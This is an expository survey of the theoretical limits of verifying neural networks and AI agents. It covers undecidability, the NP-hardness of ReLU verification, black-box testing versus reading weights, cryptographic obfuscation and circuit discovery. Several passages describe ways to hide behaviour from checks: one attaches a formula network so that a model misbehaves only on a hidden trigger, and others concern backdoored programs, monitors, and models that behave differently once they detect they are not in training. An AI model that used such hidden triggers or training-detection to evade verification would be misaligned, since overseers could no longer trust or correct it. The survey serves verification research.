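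Undecidability alone doesn't show how hard the bounded problem is, so that has to be proved separately. This holds even when a finite machine has so many possible states that exhaustive search is hopeless and "decidable in principle" may seem like a technicality. A laptop is one such machine, and computer scientists usually treat it as a Turing machine because the finite limit rarely matters. Sometimes the construction used to prove undecidability also shows how hard the bounded problem is. Sälzer and colleagues, for example, reuse their tiling puzzle to show that the question is NP-complete for texts of limited length, although this is only a worst-case result.

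Li and Wang's theorem also implies that transformers with windows of polynomial length can solve every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. So no polynomial-time method can always predict such a model's eventual answer, unless all those problems have polynomial-time solutions, which most theorists doubt.

### Agents with outside memory

A language model in use is often part of a larger system that handles text that no longer fits in the context window. Cui and colleagues show that how the system does this can matter more than the model does. If the system replaces old text with a summary of limited length, it has a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is, so it cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. One could also decide, in principle, whether there is an input, of any length, that makes it write X.

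If the system keeps the whole text outside the model, feeds it in from the front, and adds each new token at the back, it has as much memory as the input has tokens. A model with a window of two tokens can then simulate any Turing machine limited to that much memory. An algorithm can still decide whether such a system writes X on a given input. But no algorithm can decide for every such system whether some input makes it write X, because the input can be a complete record of a program's run, which the system only has to check.

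If the model can read and write an unlimited external memory, the system is Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues cite evidence from Schuurmans (2023) that a real language model can carry out every step this requires. A model that can run Python programs needs even less ability, because Python is already Turing-complete.

Qiao and colleagues construct such an agent from two fixed-precision transformers, an external memory and simple tools. One transformer decides whether to stop and the other works out the next step. They also tested a practical version on arithmetic. On expressions with 30 operators, agents built from three language models beat the same models answering in a single response by 18 to 35 percentage points. This supports the idea that external memory helps with long calculations, though 30 operators is far from unlimited length.

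For agents, undecidability can return even though the model is finite. Imagine an agent with the instruction "run this program, and delete the backup when it finishes". Whether it ever deletes the backup depends on whether the program stops, and a perfect understanding of the model's weights wouldn't reveal that. Claims about a single call to the model are decidable in principle, because the model receives and returns a limited amount of text. An example is "it never issues a delete command unless the user has asked for one in the current window". If this holds for every call, it holds however long the agent runs. Real storage is finite too, but an agent that can rent more of it has no obvious fixed limit.

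### Guarantees for every finite system

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* bases its argument about all finite configurations on Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. First-order logic is the logic of "for every object" and "there is an object", and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them.

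The proof resembles the tiling argument. Given a program, one writes a sentence describing a grid in which each row is the program's memory at one moment, each row follows from the previous one by the program's rules, and some row shows that the program has stopped. Such a finite grid exists if and only if the program stops, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures if and only if the program runs forever. An algorithm that could recognise sentences that are true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

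The proof needs grids of unlimited size, because a program may run for any length of time before it stops. So the theorem does not apply to a single fixed machine, or to all machines up to a given size.

Also, the theorem rules out only a method that works for *every* sentence. A particular sentence may still be easy to prove for all finite structures at once. For example, the built-in judge in Melo and colleagues' design provides a guarantee that covers halting models of every size.

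For a single finite structure, the article relies on computational complexity instead of undecidability. It argues that checking can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. It infers that some specifications cannot be checked in sub-exponential time if P and PSPACE differ, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. PSPACE-hardness also describes only the worst case.

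The article extends its argument to systems that modify themselves by applying Rice's theorem to whether a program's next update preserves its safety. It proves that if an update rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can recognise every program whose safety status the rule preserves. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. This result doesn't rule out a safety proof for a particular series of updates. For example, a developer could replace the model in Melo and colleagues' design every week, and every output would still pass as long as each new model halts and the judge stays in place.

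## The difficulty of verifying what a finite network does

Verifying a finite network with bounded inputs is difficult because of the amount of computation required, not because the problem is undecidable. A verification problem is to determine whether a network's outputs satisfy a given condition for every input in a given region. An input for which the condition fails is called a violation.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network reads the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, along with the distance between them, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn. For one property, the region was every input in which the intruder is farther away than a set distance, and the condition was that the network advises "clear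 of conflict".

Katz and colleagues also stated the basic hardness result, that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative, and this switch is enough to encode logic.

### Turning a formula into a network

The proof starts from a standard NP-hard problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x1, or not x2, or x3", and holds if at least one of them is true. Every variable is 1 (true) or 0 (false). This expression computes the example clause:

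1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3)

The terms x1, (1 − x2) and x3 are the truth values of the three alternatives. If at least one is true, the sum inside the ReLU is 0 or less, so the ReLU gives 0 and the expression equals 1. If all are false, which happens only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the expression equals 0.

For a whole formula, it is simpler to count failures. The ReLU part alone is 1 when a clause fails and 0 when it holds, so its sum over all clauses is the number that fail.

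But a network's inputs can be fractions. If every input is 1/2, the sum inside each ReLU is −1/2, and every clause seems to hold even when no real solution exists. To prevent this, add a penalty for each input x between 0 and 1:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The penalty equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. The network's output y is the sum of all the failures and penalties. The claim that y is above 0 whenever every input lies between 0 and 1 is false exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Translating the formula into a network is quick, so a fast verifier for such claims would also give a fast method for 3-SAT. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 100 inputs and 600 hidden units.

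Suppose that each clause uses three different variables. Then y either reaches 0 somewhere or never falls below 1, and telling these two cases apart is already NP-hard, so the difficulty doesn't come from outputs very close to zero. The lower bound of 1 holds when no assignment makes the formula true. Round each number in any input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. At the rounded point, some clause fails and contributes 1 to y. Moving back to the original input lowers that contribution by at most the total distance moved, and the penalties add exactly that distance, so y is at least 1 there too.

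### Finding a violation and showing that there is none

To show that finding a violation is in NP, we need a certificate that we can check quickly. A list of which ReLUs are active works better than the violating input, whose real-number coordinates might need infinitely many digits. With that list fixed, the network computes a linear function, and linear programming, a fast method for solving systems of linear inequalities, determines whether any input in the region fits the list and violates the condition. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) directly proves a polynomial bound that an earlier argument lacked, and extends the result to every activation function whose graph is made of straight pieces.

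Confirming that there is *no* violation is coNP-complete. The class coNP is defined like NP, but with quickly checkable certificates for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, some networks satisfy their condition everywhere but have no short proof of this that can be checked quickly.

This bears directly on interpretability. Suppose that for every well-behaved network there were a short explanation of its workings, from which a computer could quickly confirm that the network never violates its condition. The explanation would be a certificate, and NP would equal coNP. It makes no difference how long researchers took to find the explanation, or how clever they were. (Predicting the output for one given input is easy, since anyone can run the network. The trouble is with claims about all inputs at once.)

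Verification remains hard for simpler architectures. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that NP-hardness persists with a single layer, simple conditions and very few requirements on the weights. The expanded version from 2022 shows that ReLU units alone are enough for NP-hardness. The network built above from a formula also has only one hidden layer.

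Verification can be easier when a network has few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line. A layer of 300 units draws 300 lines, which divide the plane into at most 45,151 pieces, and the network is linear on each. A verifier can check them all. But the number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and networks that read images or text have a great many inputs.

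### Whether P still differs from NP

All this hardness would disappear if P equalled NP. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. Through the translation above, the hypothesis implied that verifying a ReLU network can take time exponential in its number of inputs. Verification may still take that long, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to show it.

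The new algorithm does not threaten hardness in practice. Lance Fortnow, in his Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives its running time as roughly 2 raised to n·log log n/√log n. The factor multiplying n shrinks extremely slowly. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, it is still 0.97 for a million variables. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same is probably true of network verification, since a formula describing a network's arithmetic needs variables for the digits of its sums.

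In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The result concerns circuits that only add and multiply, and it does not settle whether P and NP differ. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a reason to expect a gap between the two questions, and that reason also helps explain why ReLU networks are hard to verify. Circuits that only add and multiply compute polynomials. One can test whether a polynomial of moderate degree is zero everywhere by trying a few random inputs from a large range, because a non-zero polynomial is rarely zero. A ReLU network, however, can be zero almost everywhere without being zero everywhere. With 100 inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x100 − 99) is positive only in a tiny corner near the point where every input is 1, and random inputs will practically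 never land there.

P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow considers it far out of reach. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the October result lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the November result raised it to 96%. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that a proof that P = NP need not supply a method fast enough to use, so even such a proof might not help verifiers.

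### A Rice's theorem for finite circuits

Rice's theorem shows that every non-trivial behavioural property of programs is undecidable. The analogous claim for finite networks, that every such property is NP-hard to verify, is false. For example, a single run determines whether a network outputs 1 when every input is 0.

*Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory* (Borchert and Stephan, 1996) proves a version of Rice's theorem for Boolean circuits, in which every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard. Boolean circuits are loop-free arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates, unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. A counting property depends only on the number of inputs that make the circuit output 1, the proportion that do, or the difference between the numbers of inputs that give 1 and 0. Examples include "outputs 1 for an even number of inputs"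 and "outputs 1 for most inputs".

UP contains the NP problems in which every "yes" answer has exactly one certificate. One such problem is deciding whether a whole number has a prime factor below a given limit. The certificate is the full list of the number's prime factors, in order. So a fast test for any one counting property would also give a fast way to factor large numbers, and the security of much of today's encryption depends on nobody having one.

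For plain counts, the proof is short:

1. Because the property is non-trivial, there is some number k such that it gives different verdicts on circuits that accept k inputs and circuits that accept k + 1. (To accept an input is to output 1 for it.)
2. Take any question in UP and build a circuit that reads a proposed certificate and accepts it if it is correct. This circuit accepts one input if the answer is "yes" and none if it is "no".
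3. Add spare inputs that can switch the circuit into a second mode, in which it accepts exactly k inputs and ignores the question.
4. The combined circuit accepts k + 1 inputs if the answer is "yes" and k if it is "no", so testing the property answers the question.

The theorem also applies to ReLU networks with inputs of 0 and 1, because they can implement every gate. For example, the unit h2 in the XOR network computes AND, and 1 − x computes NOT.

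UP-hardness is a weaker result than NP-hardness, because UP is contained in NP. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* (Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 1999) shows that the result cannot be strengthened to hardness for SPP, a larger class, unless some unlikely relations hold between complexity classes. The result also concerns exact counts. Testing ten thousand random inputs is enough to estimate the proportion that a network accepts to within about one percentage point. That is precise enough for many purposes, but it cannot establish that the network *never* accepts.

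### Splitting into cases and propagating bounds

Complete verifiers search through cases. For the XOR network with inputs between 0 and 1, this closes the gap that interval arithmetic left between a bound of 2 and the true maximum of 1. Write s for x1 + x2. The unit h1 always equals s, because s is never negative, which leaves two cases for h2:

- If s is at most 1, h2 is 0 and the output is s, which is at most 1.
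- If s is at least 1, h2 is s − 1 and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is also at most 1.

Verifying a network with n ReLUs can involve 2^n cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 8 layers and 300 ReLUs, so the number of cases can reach 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

Katz and colleagues avoided most of those cases by delaying the splits. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first doesn't require the output to equal the maximum of 0 and the input. Reluplex then fixes violations of this rule and of the inequalities one at a time. Sometimes it has to assume that a unit is active or inactive, and backtrack if the assumption leads to a contradiction. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes, some splits may be necessary to guarantee that the search ends, but in many cases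 the program doesn't need them. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, Reluplex could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

The other family of verifiers propagates bounds, as in the earlier interval example, and never splits. These verifiers are sound and fast, since one pass costs little more than running the network, but they are incomplete. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

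y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the verifier computes an upper bound of 2 for y. But the two units are never active together, so y is the distance of x from zero, and its maximum is 1. The verifier therefore can't certify that y stays below 1.5, even though it does.

The error can grow with depth. If a second copy of the same network takes 2y − 1 as its input, the true range of that input is again −1 to 1, so the second output is also at most 1. But the verifier calculates the input range as −1 to 3, which gives a maximum output of 4. Each further copy doubles the bound, so after ten copies it is 1,024, while the true maximum is still 1.

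A verifier can fix the first copy by splitting the input range at zero and bounding each half separately, which gives exactly 1 on both sides. More generally, a verifier can combine the two approaches by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, and the method remains complete if it can keep splitting until every unit is settled. The problem is still NP-hard, but this method focuses computation where it is most likely to help.

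### What hardness means for trained networks

Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas are artificial, and nobody has shown that training tends to produce similar ones. The ACAS Xu results are evidence that some trained networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course, and that small changes to certain inputs don't alter the advice. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

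Developers of verifiers now compare their programs in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the programs on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before seeing the final test problems. This second rule matters for judging worst-case hardness because a program tuned to known problems could look much faster than it would be on new ones.

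The difficulty of a problem depends heavily on the region. If simple bounds show that all but k of the ReLUs stay either active or inactive throughout the region, only 2^k cases remain. For k = 20 that is about a million linear programs, which is feasible. Many units may never switch in the small region covered by a claim about slight changes to one image, but almost all of them can switch when the claim covers every possible prompt. Language models are also far larger than ACAS Xu, and their attention step uses softmax, which is not piecewise linear and so cannot be split into linear cases.

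Worst-case hardness matters more when someone has a motive to make verification difficult. A developer who wanted to hide a behaviour could attach the formula network from the proof to an ordinary model and have the model misbehave only when y is zero.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The proofs so far use exact real numbers, but computers round. Common 32-bit floating-point numbers hold 24 significant binary digits, so they can't represent 16,777,217, which needs 25. Consider this network, for x between 0 and 1:

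y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

Over the real numbers, y equals x, and a verifier could prove it. In 32-bit arithmetic with the usual rounding, the first sum is always 16,777,216 and y is always 0, so the proof doesn't hold for the network as it actually runs. The weights in this example are unrealistic, and rounding usually changes the results of ordinary networks far less, but it can still break a property that holds only by a small margin. Results also depend on the order of additions. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1, so two chips that add in different orders can produce different outputs for the same network and input.

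One remedy for rounding error is to prove the property with a margin larger than the worst possible error. The networks built from formulas leave room for this margin, because their outputs either reach 0 or stay at 1 and above. The hard cases therefore remain hard even with rounding.

A verifier can itself make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic among the details crucial to Reluplex's performance, so there is a trade-off between speed and certainty. A bound-propagating verifier can stay sound by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. A case-splitting verifier can record its reasoning for each case so that a slower program can recheck it in exact arithmetic.

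### Writing down the condition

A verifier needs a condition that a computer can evaluate. For ACAS Xu, distance, course and advice are all numbers that enter or leave the network, so the properties are easy to write as inequalities. This is harder for image classifiers, because nobody can write inequalities for "every picture of a stop sign". Researchers often verify a substitute instead, such as "every picture whose pixels differ from this one by at most 1%". A network can pass that test on a thousand pictures and still misread a stop sign with snow on it.

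"Never outputs anything harmful" has no such obvious substitute. A list of banned phrases is easy to check, but it misses paraphrases and wrongly flags news reports that quote the phrases. The same sentence about mixing two cleaning products can be a warning or an instruction, depending on who asked and why. Deception is even harder to check because it depends on facts outside the text. "The shop is closed" may be true on Sunday and false on Monday. If it is false, whether it is a lie or a mistake depends on what information the system had.

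One way around this is to train a second network as the judge and verify that it accepts everything the model produces, rather than filter outputs as Melo and colleagues do. Formally, this is an ordinary verification problem about one larger network that combines the model and the judge. The guarantee is again only as good as the judge. The proof must also cover every input, including very strange ones, so if the judge wrongly rejects a single output that the model can produce, the property is false and no proof exists.

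One could also define deception by what happens inside the model, for example as asserting a statement while representing it as false. A verifier for ReLU networks already treats every hidden activation as a variable, so "the activation along this direction is above 0.5" is as easy to write as a condition on the output. But someone first has to establish that the direction stands for "this statement is false" across the whole region, and the verifier can't do that. If the direction stands for something else, the proof is still valid, but it isn't about deception.

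## What reading the weights adds to testing inputs

Verifiers such as Reluplex read a network's weights. Someone who can only choose inputs and look at outputs has much less information, because any finite number of tests leaves other inputs untried.

If a function reads 64 bits and has returned 0 on every test so far, only all 2^64 tests can rule out a single exception. A billion random inputs have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including it. Even a quantum computer would need a number of queries proportional to the square root, 2^32, according to Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*

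Testing works much better when the tester already knows a lot about the function. If the function is known to have the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c, three well-chosen tests determine it, so reading its code would add nothing.

Agarwal illustrates the limits of testing with a threshold classifier, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when 0.04 < x ≤ 0.06. A tester who tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart, so a sound tester must certify neither.

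Agarwal derives a general bound from this. Any n test inputs cut the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the cut-off is in the middle of that interval, all thresholds inside the interval give the same answers on every test. A sound tester must therefore reject them all, including the aligned half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and a cut-off of 0.05, the tester rejects every aligned classifier.

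The bound depends on choosing the cut-off after the tests. A tester who knows the cut-off is 0.05 can try x = 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05, so this one test settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. A tester who doesn't know the cut-off can still choose each input based on earlier outputs and halve the remaining range each time, which locates θ to within 1/512 after nine tests. Neither method works for the 64-bit function, because each output of 0 rules out an exception at only one input and gives no hint about where to look next.

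### Agarwal's trilemma for someone who can read the weights

Agarwal gives two arguments that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. The first is computational and rests on the hardness of verification. The second is statistical. A tractable verifier can run only polynomially many tests, and some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same results on all of them, so the verifier must give both the same verdict. A sound verifier must reject the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one and is incomplete. Agarwal argues that this second limit would remain even if P equalled NP.

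The statistical argument fails for a verifier with white-box access. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that the verifier's verdict depends only on test results. A verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05, a method that is sound, complete and very fast, and needs no tests. Similarly, if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could read a ReLU network's weights and determine whether any input in a region violates a linear condition, however many inputs the region contains. For white-box methods, then, the trilemma rests on the computational argument alone, and it applies only to classes of networks rich enough to make verification hard.

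Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval arithmetic certified smaller boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but none covering 64% or more. It fails on larger boxes because its bounds become too loose. Since it works from the weights and runs no tests, this failure is not evidence for the statistical argument, although Agarwal takes it as confirmation. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so a complete verifier could easily determine whether the output stays at or above 0.5 on the whole square.

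The statistical argument still applies to white-box research that relies on running the network. Recording activations on a thousand prompts is a form of testing, though it yields far more information than the outputs alone. Random inputs practically never activate the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x100 − 99) from the comparison with polynomials, so a researcher who only records activations would probably conclude that it does nothing. The weights and bias show immediately that it fires when all the inputs are close to 1.

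Sometimes reading the structure makes testing unnecessary. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose someone may have altered a small tree to change its answer on one randomly chosen input and on very few others. A monitor receives the tree and a single input, and must judge whether it is the chosen one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove that if inputs are uniformly random, the monitor only needs to count the checks on the way to the leaf and flag the input if there are too many.

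This works because a leaf that is d questions deep receives a 2^−d share of all inputs. A change that affects very few inputs therefore needs a deep leaf, which random inputs rarely reach. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million gets past 30 questions.

Boolean formulas are harder to monitor in this way. Christiano and colleagues describe one that differs from a simple formula on exactly one input, yet each of its gates receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. Checking the gates for unusual inputs would therefore miss the exception, but rewriting the formula exposes it.

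### How much a program's code must reveal

Cryptographers have studied how unreadable a program can be. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it is unintelligible in some precise sense but still computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. The most ambitious version, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that an efficient observer who can only run the program and knows its size could work out anything that an efficient observer could work out from the rewritten code, with almost the same probability.

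In 2001, seven computer scientists proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. The full version of their work is Barak, Goldreich and colleagues' *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010). The core of the proof uses two programs that share a random password and a random reply, each 100 bits long:

- Program C returns the reply when its input is the password, and returns zeros for every other input.
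- Program D takes the text of another program and runs it on the password. It returns 1 if the result is the reply, and 0 otherwise. (A time limit ensures that D always stops.)

Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly never guess the password or the reply, so both programs will seem to return only zeros. Someone who has their texts can give the text of C to D, and D returns 1. If C were replaced by a program that always returns zeros, D would return 0. Having the texts therefore lets someone tell the two cases apart without learning the password, which they couldn't do just by running the programs. Obfuscating C doesn't prevent this, because the obfuscated C still returns the reply when D runs it on the password.

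Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program, with an added input bit that selects between them. Finite circuits need more work, because an obfuscated circuit may be too large to fit into its own input. They solve this by letting the reader evaluate C gate by gate on encrypted values, with D's help.

This encryption requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, as Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains. However, an efficient obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function, so it can be proved without any unproven assumption that no efficient virtual black-box obfuscator works for all circuits.

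If one-way functions exist, reading a circuit can reveal far more than testing it. Barak and colleagues construct a family of circuits whose original code anyone can quickly reconstruct from any circuit that computes the same function. Yet an efficient tester can't predict a particular bit of that code noticeably better than by guessing.

The result also covers simple neural networks. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, some members of such a family are threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold unit outputs 1 when a sum s reaches a value t, and when both are whole numbers, two ReLUs can do the same job:

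ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t)

Some ReLU networks of fixed depth have weights that reveal more than any feasible amount of testing does, however someone rewrites them. This is only mildly good news for interpretability, because Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and their theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary network's weights reveal anything its developers want to know.

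### A scaled-down Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem might suggest that a program is only useful to run, not to read. Even the easy behavioural properties of finite circuits fit this idea. For example, a single run shows what a circuit outputs when every input is 0, without anyone reading the code. Barak and colleagues therefore conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a behavioural property by reading a circuit, another efficient algorithm can decide it by running the circuit, knowing only its size. They called this a scaled-down Rice's theorem.

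They showed that, if one-way functions exist, a broader version of the conjecture is false. In the broader version, the algorithm that reads circuits has to be right only on a specified collection. In their counterexample, the collection contains every circuit equivalent to a member of their special family, and the property is the value of the bit that testers can't predict. The algorithm can find that bit by reconstructing the original code. They neither proved nor refuted the original conjecture, which covers only properties that the algorithm can decide for *all* circuits.

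Impagliazzo and colleagues call the conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis and explain why it is so hard to prove. Determining whether a circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1 takes about 2^n tests. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can determine this by reading the circuit either, so a proof of the hypothesis would also prove that P and NP differ.

They also argue that the hypothesis is hard to refute. Certain kinds of counterexample would give unexpectedly small circuits for deciding whether other circuits ever output 1, which would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This argument is weaker now that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis itself. It still has some force, because the new algorithm is for 3-SAT, and translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds roughly one variable per gate, so the algorithm doesn't give the small circuits that a strong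 counterexample would.

Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, describe the original conjecture as a major open problem but prove versions for much weaker observers. One example is an observer that is itself a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size. Such an observer can't compute parity, which is whether an odd number of bits are 1. Given any behavioural property that one circuit has and another lacks, we can build a third circuit that computes the parity of a fixed string and then imitates one of the two, depending on the result. An observer that could decide whether this third circuit has the property would thereby compute the string's parity, so these observers can't decide any non-trivial behavioural property of general circuits from the circuits' code. A simple classifier that reads weights to automate interpretability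 faces a similar problem, since it may not have enough computing power even to work out what the network does on one input.

For some search problems, code doesn't help even strong observers much. In any group of six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. In the same way, any very large network of acquaintances contains a sizeable group of one kind or the other. *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems* considers a network so large that only a program can describe it, by computing whether any two people know each other. Finding such a group is hard even with the program's full code, provided that collision-resistant hash functions exist. (These are functions that shorten their input, but for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.)

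### Hiding which program one started from

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which their impossibility proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that, when two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient observer given a rewritten version of one can tell which it came from noticeably better than by guessing.

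One extremely slow obfuscator of this kind lists all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and returns the first that computes the same function as the original. Two originals of the same size that compute the same function therefore give the same result, so nobody can tell from the result which one was the source.

Efficient versions took much longer to find. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built one whose security rests on four well-studied assumptions. In a later survey, Jain and colleagues count three assumptions and say that all earlier mathematical approaches relied on new ones, many of which turned out to be false.

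Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) prove in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that, if these obfuscators exist, strong forms of virtual black-box obfuscation are impossible even for natural programs, including all families of pseudorandom functions, which are standard tools in cryptography. Code would then reveal more than queries do in programs that weren't contrived to show the gap.

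Indistinguishability obfuscation limits claims about *how* a network computes something. The XOR network has one unit that can count its inputs and another that detects when both are 1. A different network computes the same function on inputs of 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Here one unit detects "only the first" and the other detects "only the second". Large programs can differ in the same way as these two tiny networks. If someone pads two such programs to the same size and obfuscates one of them, no efficient observer can establish which method the original used. The alphabetical obfuscator may remove the original method entirely, because the first circuit on the list might use neither method. This is a stronger limit than the fact that several algorithms can fit one network, because the observer can't recover the original method even when only two candidates remain.

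The obfuscated program computes the same function as the original, so every test gives the same result. It also still reveals whatever *every* program for that function reveals, as in the password example. But under cryptographic assumptions, some programs contain hidden behaviours that no efficient observer can find, even with full access to the code or weights.

These assumptions could turn out to be false. If P equalled NP, for example, one-way functions would not exist. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a smaller worry. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-authored that hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that the result doesn't threaten computer security, though work building on it might force people to strengthen their encryption. The interview appears in Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*

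### Obfuscated programs and trained networks

People design obfuscators to make programs unreadable, but ordinary software can be very hard to read too. Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Developers don't usually train networks to be unreadable, and Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their cryptographic constructions. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the informal sense of being very hard to read.

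No known theorem establishes how readable trained networks are. Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors shows that at least some parts of one image classifier are readable, but it is weak evidence about the rest of that classifier and even weaker evidence about large language models.

Christiano and colleagues study altered programs as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because an adversary in their formal setting must make the alteration work for a randomly chosen input, whereas the behaviour of a trained model would have to arise from its architecture and training data. Developers also have access to the entire training process, including the data. This access may be enough to find the inputs that trigger the behaviour even if the weights are unreadable,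 but nobody has proved that it is.

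## The difficulty of finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Even if every unit in a network were readable, explaining one behaviour would still require finding the units that produce it. A network with 300 units has 2^300 subsets of units, or about 2 × 10^90, and each is a candidate circuit. That number alone doesn't make the search hard, because some problems with as many candidates can be solved quickly. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out which versions of the search are hard in plain feedforward networks. Transformers contain such networks in every layer, so the results also bear on searches for circuits of individual units in language models.

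### Sufficient, necessary and patched circuits

In the XOR network, the hidden unit h1 adds the two inputs, h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is ReLU(h1 − 2·h2). Suppose a researcher can remove only the hidden units, by fixing them at zero.

A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the researcher removes everything else. On the input (0, 1), h1 alone is sufficient because it outputs 1, as the whole network does. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. It is minimum if no other sufficient circuit in the network has fewer units.

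A necessary circuit is a set of units that overlaps every sufficient circuit, so removing it leaves no sufficient circuit intact. On (0, 1), h1 is both necessary and sufficient.

Fixing units at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since a unit may rarely be at zero in normal use. Patching instead copies activations from a run on a reference input. A patched circuit is a set of units whose copied activations are enough to produce the reference output while all other units keep their activations from the current input. For example, if the reference input is (1, 1), the reference output is 0. Copying h2 from the reference run into a run on (0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0. Doing the same on (1, 0) or (0, 0) also gives 0, so h2 is a patched circuit for these three inputs. Copying h1 instead gives 2 on (0, 1), so h1 is not a patched circuit for them.

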